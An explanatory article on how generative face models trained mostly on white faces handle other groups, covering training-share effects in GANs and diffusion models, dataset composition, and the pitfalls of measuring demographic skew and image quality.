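# Generative image models trained mostly on one group of faces: what happens to faces from another

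## What a face generator learns and whose faces it learns from

Generative image models learn from a large collection of pictures how to make new ones of the same kind. Many of them make human faces, and their training collections hold mostly white faces. PULSE is a tool that turns a pixelated portrait into a sharp one. In a much-discussed example from June 2020, a user gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, and it produced a picture of a white man. The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020) described similar results for the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The Duke University group that made PULSE thought the bias probably came from the pictures used to train the tool's face generator, but allowed that other factors might contribute.

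### From a list of numbers to a face

A digital photograph is a list of numbers. A colour portrait of 1024 by 1024 pixels has three brightness values for each pixel, or about 3.1 million in all. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) defines a generative model as a neural network that learns a probability distribution over such lists and can then draw new ones from it. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, and training changes them gradually so that the model's distribution more closely matches that of the pictures it trains on. That mix of pictures, including each group's share of it, is called the training distribution. If 4% of the training faces are Black, a model that learned its task perfectly would make Black faces 4% of the time, whatever their share of the world's population.

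PULSE relied on StyleGAN, a generator from the chip company Nvidia. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced it. StyleGAN turns a list of 512 random numbers, called a latent code, into a face. All possible codes together form the latent space. Training determines what each number means, and nobody decides this in advance.

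The codes come from a fixed random source, so, as Karras and colleagues point out, the chance of drawing any combination of features must match how often that combination occurs in the training pictures. Common kinds of face therefore take up more of the latent space, measured by the chance of landing there, than rare ones. In their example, the training set contains no long-haired men, and the mapping from codes to faces bends so that no code produces one.

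StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which means that two networks train against each other. The generator turns random codes into pictures. The discriminator receives real and generated pictures and gives each one a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the chance that it is real. Training alternates between improving the discriminator and changing the generator so that its pictures score higher. Chen (2026), in *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*, derives what the best possible discriminator would output for a picture x:

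D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_model(x))

Here p_data(x) is the probability of x among the training pictures and p_model(x) is its probability among the generated ones. Suppose a kind of face makes up 4% of the training pictures but only 2% of the output. The best discriminator gives such faces a score of 4/(4 + 2), or about 0.67, and the generator can lower its loss by producing more of them. No further improvement is possible once the two distributions match and every picture scores 0.5. In theory, therefore, a GAN reproduces the training shares exactly.

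Real training can stop short of that point. Chen describes mode collapse, where the generator produces only part of the variety in the data because that part is enough to confuse the discriminator. The generator learns only from the scores its own pictures receive, so once it stops making some kind of face, it gets no scores that would push it to make such faces again.

Diffusion models, the family that includes the text-to-image system Stable Diffusion, go about it differently. Training mixes random noise into real pictures, a little at a time, until nothing but noise remains. After t steps the picture has become

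x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where x_0 is the original, ε is random noise, and ᾱ_t is a number that falls from 1 towards 0 as the steps go on. The network learns to undo these steps. To make a new picture it starts from pure noise and works backwards, and the starting noise does the job of a latent code. Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the picture, which *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (2024) puts at 16,384 numbers.

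At each step the network has to supply the direction in which a small change would make the current noisy picture, x, more probable. This direction is the score, written ∇ log p(x), which is the slope of the logarithm of the probability. If the data form a single bell-shaped cluster, the score points to the middle of it, and is larger the further away x lies. With two clusters, the score points more towards whichever has more influence at x, and that influence depends partly on each cluster's share of the data. If two clusters have equal width and one holds 96% of the faces and the other 4%, the large cluster pulls 24 times as hard as the small one at a point midway between them. Close to the small cluster, the small cluster has more influence. Many samplers also add a little noise as they go, which keeps pictures from simply moving to the nearest peak in probability.

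The training penalty is different too. A diffusion model trains by raising a lower bound on the likelihood, the probability that it assigns to the real pictures. Raising the likelihood itself amounts to lowering the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch equal to the average of log(p_data/p_model) over the training data. This average would be infinite if the model gave zero probability to something that occurs in the data. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* explains that the model therefore has to put some probability wherever there are data, but that probability can still be very small. If we count only the error in group shares, halving a group from 50% to 25% adds a penalty of 0.144, while halving a group from 4% to 2% adds 0.008, about eighteen times less.

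### Faces a model seldom makes and faces it cannot make

An image made of 3.1 million random pixel values looks like television static, as does nearly every possible arrangement of pixels. Realistic pictures are a tiny exception, and the set they form is oddly shaped. *The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning* (2020) notes that the pixel-by-pixel average of two natural photographs is not a natural photograph. The set is more like a thin, curved sheet running through the enormous space of possible images. Turning the head slightly or dimming the light moves a portrait along the sheet, while changing pixels at random moves it off.

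Mathematicians call such a sheet a manifold. A model's image manifold is the small region of all possible pixel arrangements that the model treats as realistic images. The hypothesis that real photographs lie on or near a manifold is controversial, according to *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021), though the paper also lists a good deal of experimental support for it. There may be several separate manifolds, as *Deep Learning and Synthetic Media* (2022) suggests for faces and tropical beaches.

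A generator may be able to produce faces from a rare group but give them low probability. If such faces appear once in every thousand images, ten thousand samples should include about ten, and a deliberate search of the latent space can find more. But if no latent code produces a particular face, generating more images will not help, and a search will end at the nearest face the generator can make, which may belong to somebody who looks quite different.

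Image generators can fail to produce things that appear in their training data. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau and colleagues (2019) compared the objects in a training set of church photographs with those in a GAN's output and found that the generator had left out people, cars and fences. They then tried to make the network redraw individual photographs, and the differences showed which objects it could not draw. Their generators made scenes, not portraits, so the study is little evidence of how often face generators have similar gaps, or whose faces those gaps affect.

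Faces that are rare in the training data may be generated badly as well as rarely. Karras and colleagues observe that parts of the training data with few examples are likely to be hard for a generator to learn, and they call this an open problem for all kinds of generative models.

### Guessing a face from a poor picture

Everything so far concerns free generation, which means producing new faces without a photograph of a particular person as input. A model doing this can produce too few faces of some group. PULSE instead performs reconstruction, which means producing a full face from a blurred, shrunken or damaged picture of a real one. Reconstruction can alter a particular person's face, even if the model generates every group in the right numbers.

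Reconstruction is a guess from incomplete evidence, and the rule for such guesses is Bayes' rule. For example, a cook might have 25 unlabelled tins, 24 of tomatoes and one of peaches. Shaking a tin identifies its contents correctly four times in five. The cook picks a tin at random and shakes it, and it sounds like peaches. The prior, which is the probability before the evidence, was 1 in 25 for peaches. The peach tin would sound like peaches with probability 0.8, which gives it a weight of 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. Each of the 24 tomato tins would sound like peaches with probability 0.2, which gives them a combined weight of 24 × 0.2 = 4.8. The posterior, which is the probability after combining the prior with the evidence, is therefore 0.8/(0.8 + 4.8), or one in seven.

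The tin most likely holds tomatoes, even though it sounds like peaches. A cook who always names the likelier content will say "tomatoes" for every tin and be right 24 times out of 25, but will miss every tin of peaches. With a more accurate test, one that is right 99 times in 100, the chance of peaches after a peach-like result rises to about 80%.

For faces the rule reads

p(face | blurred picture) = p(blurred picture | face) × p(face) / p(blurred picture)

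The last factor in the numerator, p(face), is the prior, which a generative model learns from its training distribution. The first factor measures how well a candidate face, once blurred, would match the input. The prior hardly matters when the input is sharp, because few faces match it, but it largely determines which face the model produces when the input is very blurred, because a great many faces then match about equally well.

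### Whose faces are in the collections

Much of the research on face generators draws on three collections. Karras and colleagues built one of them, Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), alongside StyleGAN. It holds 70,000 portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The team kept only pictures under permissive licences, used software to align and crop the faces, and paid online workers to remove statues, paintings and photos of photos. FFHQ covers far more ages and ethnicities than the celebrity collection the team had used before, but they say it inherits "all the biases" of Flickr.

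FFHQ comes without race labels. In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) had online workers label a random sample of 1,000 of its pictures. The workers marked 69% as white, 4% as Black and 27% as neither. These labels record perceived race, not how the people pictured identify. The 4% figure has a margin of error of a little over one percentage point, so the full dataset has somewhere between about 2,000 and 3,650 Black faces, compared with about 48,000 white ones.

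CelebA is larger, with about 200,000 photographs of celebrities and labels for 40 features such as eyeglasses or blond hair. It has no race labels either. In *FairFace*, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) estimated the racial make-up of unlabelled collections like this one from 3,000 random pictures each. They found that most face collections lean towards white faces, especially those built around celebrities or politicians. In *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024) copied CelebA's estimated mix into a training collection of about 20,000 pictures. More than 80% of the faces were labelled White, and only 0.05%, or about ten pictures, were Southeast Asian.

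Kärkkäinen and Joo built FairFace to be more racially balanced. Its 108,501 pictures fall into seven categories of roughly equal size: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. They began with 7,125 faces drawn at random from a public archive of Flickr pictures, had workers label them, and used the labels to estimate the racial mix of each country's photographs. They then sampled some countries more heavily than others, and excluded the United States and Europe once they had enough white faces. They still found so few Native Americans and Pacific Islanders that they dropped both categories.

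Most large face collections come from newspapers, Wikipedia or web searches, and Kärkkäinen and Joo argue that white people use these outlets more, or appear in them more. They also cite a count in which 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, came from the United States. Someone who collects whatever faces are most common online will reproduce this imbalance without intending to. FFHQ's high-resolution requirement may skew its pictures further, towards people with good cameras, though that is a guess.

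Demographic skew is a difference between the groups' shares in a dataset or output and their shares in some stated reference, such as the world population or an equal split. FairFace is close to an equal split, so it is skewed relative to the world population. The Verge points out that a collection matching the population of the United Kingdom would be mostly white. A model trained on it could still do worse on people who aren't white.

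### Three kinds of shift

Group shares are the most visible difference between one collection and another, and the easiest to put a number on. Two more differences matter for faces. The probability of a picture in a collection is a sum over groups and photographic conditions, each term being

(share of the group) × (probability of these conditions, given the group) × (probability of the picture, given both)

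and any of the three factors can change while the other two stay put.

People within a group vary in appearance, and a dataset may not cover that variety. Kärkkäinen and Joo remark that actors may be better looking than most people and politicians older, and that a web search for "Asian boy" may return stereotypes or celebrities. They also find that skin colour varies too much within each of their categories to separate East Asian from White faces. Doubling the number of Black faces in a dataset might do little for older Black people if the new pictures mostly showed young actors. The group's share would rise, but the training data would still include very few faces like theirs.

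Photographic conditions are the crop, pose, lighting and camera. FFHQ's faces are all aligned and cropped the same way, while FairFace has other crops and camera angles. Laszkiewicz and colleagues found that restoration models trained on FFHQ or CelebA rebuilt FairFace pictures poorly for this reason, and they had to retrain every model from scratch before they could compare groups. Without that step, someone who got bad results from an FFHQ model on FairFace portraits of Black people might blame the 4% share, even though the crop would have spoiled white faces too. Lighting can mislead even more, because it changes the skin colour that a camera records, so a difference in how people were lit can be mistaken for a difference in how they look.

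## How researchers count groups and judge quality in generated faces

To count the groups in a generator's output, researchers generate many faces, label each one, work out each group's share and compare the shares with a reference. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, did this for eight text-to-image systems. Their prompts asked for a photorealistic portrait of a person, either with no emotion named or with one of six, such as "happy" or "fearful". They kept 1,000 faces for each combination of system and prompt, 56,000 in all. A classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, then estimated the gender, race and age of each face. Kärkkäinen and Joo had released it with the FairFace collection.

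Wei and colleagues replaced every image in which their software found no face, so those images were never counted. Prompts for fearful people had the highest rejection rates, because several systems drew people hiding their faces behind their hands. If such software misses some groups' faces more often than others', the groups' shares will be skewed before any labelling starts.

### Choosing the reference

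Suppose a generator trained on FFHQ makes 4% Black faces. That matches the share in its training data, so compared with that data there is no skew. Wei and colleagues put the Black share of the world population at 16.9%, and by that standard the generator makes less than a quarter of the Black faces it should. Laszkiewicz and colleagues use seven equal groups as their reference, which would make the target 14.3%. Only the comparison with the training data shows whether the model changed the mix it learned from, while the other two show whether its output falls short of the world population share or an equal share, whatever the cause.

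Researchers sometimes confuse bias copied from the training data with bias amplification, which means the majority group's share is larger in the output than in the training data. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) points out that comparing generated pictures with real-world statistics cannot establish amplification, because the model may have copied a skewed collection. For text-to-image systems, comparing with the training data can also mislead, because training captions are detailed and test prompts are short. The paper cites work by Seshadri and colleagues, who found that this mismatch explained much, but not all, of Stable Diffusion's apparent amplification of gender stereotypes.

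The world population is a rough reference too, since nobody collects global statistics on race. Wei and colleagues assigned most countries to a single racial group by region and used census figures for mixed countries such as the United States. They put Latin America and the Caribbean in "Others", which presumably includes many Black people who live there. For the emotion prompts, they compared each system's output with its own output when the prompt named no emotion, which isolates the effect of the added word.

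Counting one attribute at a time can also hide a gap. In Wei and colleagues' neutral portraits from Stable Diffusion 3.5, 13.9% of the faces were Black, 17.2% were female and 97.4% were under 40. If these attributes were independent, about 2.3% of the faces would be Black women and girls under 40, but only 0.6% were.

### How reliable the race labels are

A generated face does not belong to a real person who could say how they identify, so its race label can only describe perceived race. Reconstructions depict real people, who may identify differently from how a viewer or classifier would label them, so the distinction between perceived and self-identified race matters there.

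Maluleke and colleagues had three online workers label each picture as Black, white, neither, or "cannot determine". They hid test questions among the real ones and threw out the work of anyone who got too many wrong or answered repeats inconsistently. On 1,000 FairFace pictures, the workers' labels matched FairFace's own 76% of the time. FairFace's labels also came from online workers, so this figure measures agreement between two groups of people rather than accuracy. Confusion was lowest between Black and white faces.

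Maluleke and colleagues also trained a classifier to sort faces into Black, white and other, and it matched 84% of FairFace's labels on the same pictures. They suggest that it matched more labels than the workers did because human judgments of race are subjective. The classifier was also trained on FairFace labels, so it could have learned the original labellers' habits, an opportunity the new workers did not have. Its most common error was to put white faces in the "other" category.

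More categories make the task harder. FairFace's seven-way race classifier is right about 71% of the time on FairFace pictures, according to Laszkiewicz and colleagues. To measure how often restoration changes a face's apparent race, they kept only test photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, 200 per group. The classifier can still mislabel a faithful reconstruction, which then counts as a change of race. The selection also drops the faces that are hardest to categorise, and a restoration model may do badly on those.

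Wei and colleagues report 90% accuracy on race for the FairFace classifier, but they tested it on the Chicago Face Database, a set of standardised portraits. It did much worse on Indian and Latino faces than on the rest, so they merged these two groups with Middle Eastern faces into "Others", leaving four categories. Nineteen human raters also often confused Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces, though they identified White, Black and Asian ones with 89% to 97% accuracy. Merging makes the labels more reliable, but the count would not change if a system drew Latino faces in place of all its Indian ones.

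A classifier that works on photographs may still fail on generated faces. Wei and colleagues had the eight systems draw 100 faces for each combination of gender, race and age, then compared the classifier's labels with the prompts. The classifier was nearly perfect on gender and reliably distinguished Asian from White faces. They repeated the check for each emotion, in case expressions affected its accuracy, and found that it confused Asian and White faces at most 2% of the time. These checks are useful, but they probably overstate the classifier's accuracy a little, because a system told to draw an Asian woman may draw a stereotype, which is easier to label than the faces it makes unprompted.

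### Skin tone and lighting

Measuring skin tone avoids racial categories, and there are several scales for it. The Fitzpatrick scale has six types, and dermatologists devised it to describe how skin reacts to sun, mostly in white patients. It represents darker skin poorly. The Monk scale has ten shades and covers the world's range of skin tones better. The individual typology angle, or ITA, comes straight from the pixels:

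ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and b* is how yellow the colour is. Lighter skin has a larger angle. A patch of skin with L* = 60 and b* = 18 has an angle of 29°, which the usual cut-offs class as "intermediate". If dimmer light lowers L* to 52 and b* stays the same, the angle drops to 6°, which is below the "tan" range and puts the same skin in the "brown" class.

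The other scales have this problem too when software reads the tone from a picture. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, cites controlled experiments in which lighting, camera and background shifted apparent skin tone by more than one step on the Monk scale. In an audit of two commercial generators, Balestri used the background to correct each picture's colour balance, cut out the skin using facial landmarks, and matched its colour to the shades on each scale. This should remove some of the effect of warm or dim lighting, but nobody can check the result because a generated face has no real skin to compare it with.

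Laszkiewicz and colleagues tried ITA on FairFace, found the estimates unreliable and went back to race labels, which Maluleke and colleagues also chose. An audit that records only race can miss changes in skin tone, because an edited portrait may have lighter skin than the original and still get the same race label.

### What labelling errors do to a small share

Even a good classifier can badly miscount a rare group. Suppose 4% of a generator's faces are Black, and the classifier correctly labels 90% of them. It also wrongly labels 5% of all other faces as Black. The measured share is then

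0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.036 + 0.048 = 0.084

or 8.4%, more than twice the true figure. Over half of the faces labelled Black are mistakes. If the true share fell by half, to 2%, the measured share would fall only to 6.7%, so a large change would look like a small one.

If both error rates are known, the formula can be turned round:

true share = (measured share − false-positive rate) / (hit rate − false-positive rate) = (0.084 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.04

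In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) based their correction, CLEAM, on this formula. To test it, they had workers label about 9,000 faces from StyleGAN2, a later version of StyleGAN, and treated the workers' figure of 64.2% women as the truth. A classifier with about 97% average accuracy estimated the share at 61.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 60.2% to 61.8%. The workers' figure lies outside that interval, and generating more faces would have narrowed the interval without correcting the error.

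CLEAM averages the classifier's results over 30 batches of 400 faces and puts the average into the formula. This classifier recognised 94.7% of the women and mistook 1.7% of the men for women, so the corrected share is (0.610 − 0.017)/(0.947 − 0.017), or 63.8%. Applying the same formula to the ends of the interval gives 62.9% to 64.6%, which contains the true value. The correction reduced the error from 4.98% to 0.62% of the true share. Teo and colleagues note that three earlier methods for making generators fairer had reported improvements of 2.35%, 0.75% and 0.32%, all smaller than the error in the uncorrected measurement.

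The correction depends on accurate error rates, and for rare groups a small mistake in those rates can change the result a lot. In the example with 4% Black faces, if the real false-positive rate is 4% but the researcher believes it is 5%, the corrected share comes out at 2.9%. Teo and colleagues measured their error rates on real photographs and found them close enough for generated faces, but they worked only with two-way attributes such as gender. When they simulated different degrees of skew, the smaller group always made up at least 10%, so it is unclear how well CLEAM would do on a group at 4%.

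Wei and colleagues checked their classifier's errors but did not correct for them. In their results, the classifier labeled none of 1,000 neutral portraits from one system, SANA, as Black. A 5% false-positive rate would have produced about 50 such labels, so at least on SANA's faces, the classifier very rarely mislabels a face as Black.

### The bias ratio and its margin of error

In many experiments, researchers link two attributes in the training data and then test whether the model strengthens the link. Roos and colleagues used a version of FFHQ in which 95% of the young faces are female and 95% of the old faces are male. They generated the same number of faces for each age class and measured the bias ratio, which is the share of pictures that follow the majority pattern of young women and old men. A ratio above the dataset's 95% means the model amplified the link, and a ratio below it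 means the model weakened it. Because the ratio is an average, it can hide differences between classes. If all the young faces were female and 90% of the old ones male, it would still be 95%.

Roos and colleagues calculate the count's margin of error with the Clopper–Pearson interval. It contains every true share that would give a count at least as high as the observed one with a probability of at least 2.5%, and a count at least as low with a probability of at least 2.5%. For 950 matching faces out of 1,000, it runs from about 93.5% to 96.3%. Maluleke and colleagues use the simpler Wald interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured share and n the number of faces. The Wald interval is unreliable for very rare groups. If none of 1,000 faces is Black, it runs from zero to zero, which would mean the generator could never make a Black face, while the Clopper–Pearson interval goes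 up to about 0.37%.

Neither interval allows for labelling errors, which can make a bias appear to shrink. Roos and colleagues labelled gender by asking a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input and answers in text, whether the person in each picture was male. Suppose such a labeller is wrong about 2% of women and 2% of men. A generator that copied the 95% pattern exactly would appear to have a ratio of 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02, or 93.2%, and so to have reduced the bias. Running the same labeller over the training pictures would expose most of this error. The problem is smaller when researchers compare two settings of one model, because the labeller's mistakes affect both.

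### Scoring image quality

A generator can produce the right number of faces from a group and still draw them badly. The usual automatic measure of quality is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. It passes the training pictures and the generated ones through Inception, a network trained to recognise objects, which turns each picture into a list of numbers describing its visual features. FID then compares the averages of these lists, μ, and their covariances, Σ, which record how the features vary together:

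FID = |μ_train − μ_gen|² + Tr(Σ_train + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_train Σ_gen)^½)

Tr means the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is zero if the averages and covariances match, and lower is better.

Maluleke and colleagues trained three generators on FairFace pictures that were 80% white and 20% Black, half and half, or 20% white and 80% Black. The generators' FIDs were nearly identical, at 5.60, 5.63 and 5.68. FID compares each generator's output with its own training pictures, so a model that accurately copies a skewed collection gets a good score. FID also pools all the groups. Its first term is the squared distance between the average features of the generated and training pictures. If one group's features are off by some amount, the overall average moves by that amount times the group's share of the faces. Because the term is squared, the same flaw adds 576 times as much to it when it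 affects 96% of the faces as when it affects 4%. The second term, which compares covariances, may register some of the damage to the small group, but it also pools everyone.

Human raters saw a difference between the three generators. Maluleke and colleagues showed them pairs of pictures and asked which was more likely to be fake. The raters favoured the picture from the mostly white generator over the one from the mostly Black generator in 53.9% of comparisons. But they also favoured white faces over Black ones in 55.2% of comparisons between real photographs. The photographs of Black people may have been of lower quality, or the raters may have been biased.

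That preference could explain the whole result. In 64% of comparisons between the mostly white and the mostly Black generator, the first produces a white face and the second a Black face. In 4%, the reverse is true. If raters favour white faces as much as they did in real photographs and are otherwise indifferent, the mostly white generator should win about 53.1% of comparisons. It won 53.9%, with a margin of error of one point, so this experiment gives little reason to think that it draws better faces.

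### AI judges compared with people

Judging an edited portrait requires comparing it with the original. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) used two vision-language models for this, Gemini 3.0 Flash Preview and GPT-5-mini. The models scored 5,040 portraits from three editing systems on five-point scales. For edit success, 5 means the system fully carried out the instruction. For skin tone, 3 means no change and higher scores mean lighter skin. For race, 1 means no change and 5 means a complete change.

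Thirty people then scored 500 of the same edits, with three people to each picture. The average scores were:

| Editing system | Edit success: AI | Edit success: people | Skin tone: AI | Skin tone: people | Race change: AI | Race change: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 4.63 | 3.86 | 3.64 | 3.22 | 1.62 | 1.52 |
| Step1X-Edit | 3.90 | 2.97 | 3.46 | 3.18 | 1.36 | 1.39 |
| Qwen-Edit | 4.60 | 4.12 | 3.59 | 3.19 | 1.42 | 1.45 |

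The AI judges rated the edits as more successful than the human raters did. They also gave much higher scores for lightening. For FLUX.2-dev, their average was 0.64 above "no change", almost three times the human raters' 0.22. The average scores for race were nearly the same, but the AI judges and the human raters may have flagged different pictures. Seo and colleagues recommend using the AI scores to compare groups, not to judge single portraits.

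Part of the gap on skin tone may come from how the audit combined its two judges' scores. When the models' scores differ by one point, the formula averages them and rounds up. A 3 (no change) and a 4 (slightly lighter) therefore become a 4, which counts as lightening, but a 2 (slightly darker) and a 3 become a 3, which counts as no change.

The audit's figures for how often skin became lighter are therefore probably too high. Its finding that this happened more to some groups than others is better supported, because the human scores also differed significantly by race.

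## How the make-up of the training data carries over into generated faces

Training a diffusion model lowers its average error over the training pictures, and that average is a weighted sum over groups. Nicoletti, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics*, split the error this way:

average error = sum over groups of (share of the group) × (average error on the group)

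If 4% of the training faces are Black, the model's errors on Black faces carry 4% of the weight in the average error. Suppose a change to the network lowers the error on all other faces by 0.01 and raises the error on Black faces by 0.20. The average error still falls, because 0.96 × 0.01 = 0.0096 is more than 0.04 × 0.20 = 0.0080, so training pushes the network towards the change.

The small weight does little harm if the network can lower both errors at once. Much of what it learns from white faces, such as where the eyes sit or how light falls on a cheek, probably helps with Black faces too. Klinger, Urfin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weighting Schedules Govern What and When Score-Based Generative Models Learn* that with unlimited training time and exact optimisation, a diffusion model would learn the correct score at every noise level. A group's share of the training data starts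 to matter when training time, network size or the number of pictures is limited.

### How a diffusion model learns the size of a group

The score points towards more probable pictures. Near a cluster of similar pictures, it depends very little on that cluster's share of the training data. Suppose the data form two bell-shaped clusters on a line, both of width 1, with centres at −4 and 4, and the right-hand one holds 4% of the data. Almost all the probability at 4 comes from the right-hand cluster, so the score there would be almost the same if that cluster held 50%. The scores in the two cases differ noticeably only in the gap between the clusters, where there are almost no training examples.

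Yet diffusion models often do get the proportions right. Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, explain this by the noise that training adds, which closes the gap. The model shrinks each picture as it adds noise, so after enough steps the centres of the two clusters lie at −0.5 and 0.5 while the width is still 1. At 0.5, the left-hand curve is now 0.61 times as high as the right-hand one, before allowing for their shares. The small cluster supplies

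0.04 / (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.61) = 0.06

of the probability there, compared with 0.62 if the clusters were equal. The score now differs a great deal between the two cases, at a place where the network gets plenty of examples.

Dennehy and colleagues proved that for two bell-shaped clusters in any number of dimensions, a small error in the score, averaged over all noise levels, guarantees a small error in the share the model learns for each cluster. They also trained a model on handwritten digits, 40% ones and 60% eights, and the share of ones in its output was within 1% of the correct value. They then changed the noise schedule, which sets how quickly the noise rises and falls, so that the process spent less time at the informative noise levels. The error grew to 31%, but the digits looked as good as before. A face generator could likewise draw every face well and still get the proportions of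 different groups wrong.

The guarantee limits the error in percentage points, so it is weaker for small groups. A two-point error barely changes the share of a group at 50%, but it can halve the share of a group at 4%.

Klinger and colleagues worked out when during training a diffusion model can learn what share of the data each cluster makes up. As the model turns noise into a picture, there is a narrow range of noise levels in which it becomes settled which cluster the picture will belong to. In their analysis, a network trained only on pictures with less noise than this learns that the clusters exist but never learns their sizes, however long it trains. With noise levels near this range, it learns both together. In a test with an 80/20 split, an ordinary diffusion model first produced the two clusters almost equally often and only later moved to 80/20. If face models behave the same way,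 one that stops training early might produce too many minority faces relative to their share of the training data. However, the pattern did not show up clearly with handwritten digits, where the model learned the digits' shapes and proportions at about the same time.

### Rare groups come late and get copied early

Nicoletti and colleagues analysed a simplified network, in which only the last layer trains, on bell-shaped clusters of different sizes. A cluster becomes detectable in a noisy picture once

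(strength of the remaining picture)² × (number of dimensions) × (share of the cluster)

passes a fixed threshold. A group with 1/24 of the majority's share therefore needs the remaining picture to be √24, or about 4.9, times as strong. Generation runs from noise to picture, so the rare group becomes detectable later, when the sample may already be turning into a face from the common group. The result strictly holds only for very high-dimensional data and severe imbalance.

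When a group is rare in the training data, the model takes longer to learn what its faces look like in general, but starts memorising and reproducing its training pictures sooner. According to the theory, how varied a group's pictures are matters more than its share of the data, and the model both learns and memorises more varied groups first.

Nicoletti and colleagues checked the predictions about memorisation on Fashion MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes. They paired sneakers, the least varied class, with each of the nine other classes, and trained models on 8,000 pictures, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were sneakers. A generated picture counted as a copy if its distance to the nearest training picture was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. In the pairs they describe in detail, the model copied the more varied class before the sneakers. Giving the more varied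 class a larger share generally reduced its lead, as the theory predicts.

A face generator that copies its training images could look fairer than it is. A collection of 20,000 faces with CelebA's estimated racial mix would include about ten Southeast Asian faces. A model could match that share exactly by generating the same ten people repeatedly, and counting the faces in each group would not reveal the copying. Stopping the training earlier would reduce the copying, but the model might not yet have learned the group's general appearance.

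### How rare faces drop out of a GAN

In a GAN, the generator learns about real faces only through the discriminator, which receives them in small batches. If a group makes up 4% of the training data, a batch of 64 contains on average 2.6 faces from that group, and about 7% of batches contain none. A group that makes up 0.05% appears in about one batch in 32.

The generator's own output adds to the problem. Jain, Olmo and colleagues (2020), in *Imperfect ImaGANation*, argue that few random codes lead to faces from a small group, so the generator may get too little feedback on those faces to learn them. The argument is plausible, but we can't tell from it how small a group has to be before this happens.

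### Three mixes of Black and white faces

Maluleke and colleagues ran the most direct test. They drew three sets of 12,000 Black and white faces from FairFace, with Black faces making up 20% of the first set, 50% of the second and 80% of the third. They trained StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN2 that works better with small datasets, on each set to generate 128-by-128-pixel faces. Online workers then labelled 1,000 generated faces from each model.

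Among the faces that the workers labelled Black or white, the Black share was 20.7% (±3.1 points), 51.3% (±3.7) and 78.4% (±3.1). All three match the training shares within the margin of error. A model trained on FFHQ gave 5.7% (±1.7), and the share in FFHQ is about 5.5% when faces that are neither Black nor white are left out. All these results are for sampling without truncation, and truncation increases the imbalance.

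Moderate losses could have gone unnoticed. A fall from 20% to 18% would be consistent with the first result, and a fall from 5.5% to about 4% would be consistent with the last one, even though that fall would remove more than a quarter of the Black faces.

The shares also leave out about a third of the output. Workers labelled roughly 18% of the 3,000 FairFace-style faces as neither Black nor white, and chose "cannot determine" for another 15%, although every training picture showed a Black or white person. The "cannot determine" faces were mostly of poor quality, and made up 41% of the quarter that raters ranked lowest. If many of them were failed images of the rarer group, the model was worse at generating that group than the shares indicate.

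### Whether the rarer faces look worse

According to the paper's abstract, generated faces of either race look best when the model trained on many faces of that race. According to the introduction, however, this is true only of white faces, and Black faces look equally good whatever the racial mix of the training data.

The model trained mostly on white faces beat the evenly mixed one in 52.0% of the raters' comparisons, and the evenly mixed model beat the one trained mostly on Black faces in 51.0%. The raters also preferred white faces in real photographs, 55.2% of the time, and that preference alone would give about 51.6% in both comparisons. Both results are within the one-point margin of error of that figure, so the raters' preference could explain them without any difference in quality between the models.

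Maluleke and colleagues also used 54,000 comparisons to rank all 3,000 faces, and the abstract's statement is based on the top of this ranking. Of the 50 best Black faces, 31 came from the mostly Black model, 16 from the evenly mixed one and 3 from the mostly white one. The models make different numbers of Black faces, so even with equal quality we would expect about 27, 17 and 7. Chance alone would produce a split at least this far from the expected numbers about a quarter of the time. Among the 500 best Black faces, the numbers were 275, 161 and 64, close to the expected 267, 167 and 67.

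The supplement has a more telling comparison, between Black and white faces from the same model. Raters preferred the white face in 60% of these pairs for the mostly white model, 60% for the evenly mixed one and 55% for the mostly Black one. The last figure is about the same as for real photographs. Relative to white faces, Black faces therefore looked somewhat worse when they made up 20% of the training data than when they made up 80%. But they looked just as bad at 50% as at 20%, which would be unexpected if quality simply rose with their share of the data. The same faces appear in many pairs, so these percentages are less certain than the number of comparisons suggests.

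### Studies in which the minority shrank

Jain and colleagues collected 17,245 portraits of engineering professors from American university websites and trained two GANs on them, the simple and popular DCGAN and the more advanced ProGAN, a predecessor of StyleGAN. Workers labelled 24% of the training portraits as non-white, but only 1.3% of the faces DCGAN generated and 11.3% of those ProGAN generated.

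The samples were small, with 50 training portraits and 50 generated faces from each of three training runs. With only 50 portraits, the true non-white share of the training data could be from 13% to 38%. DCGAN's drop in the non-white share is far too large to be explained by sampling error, but this is less certain for ProGAN's drop.

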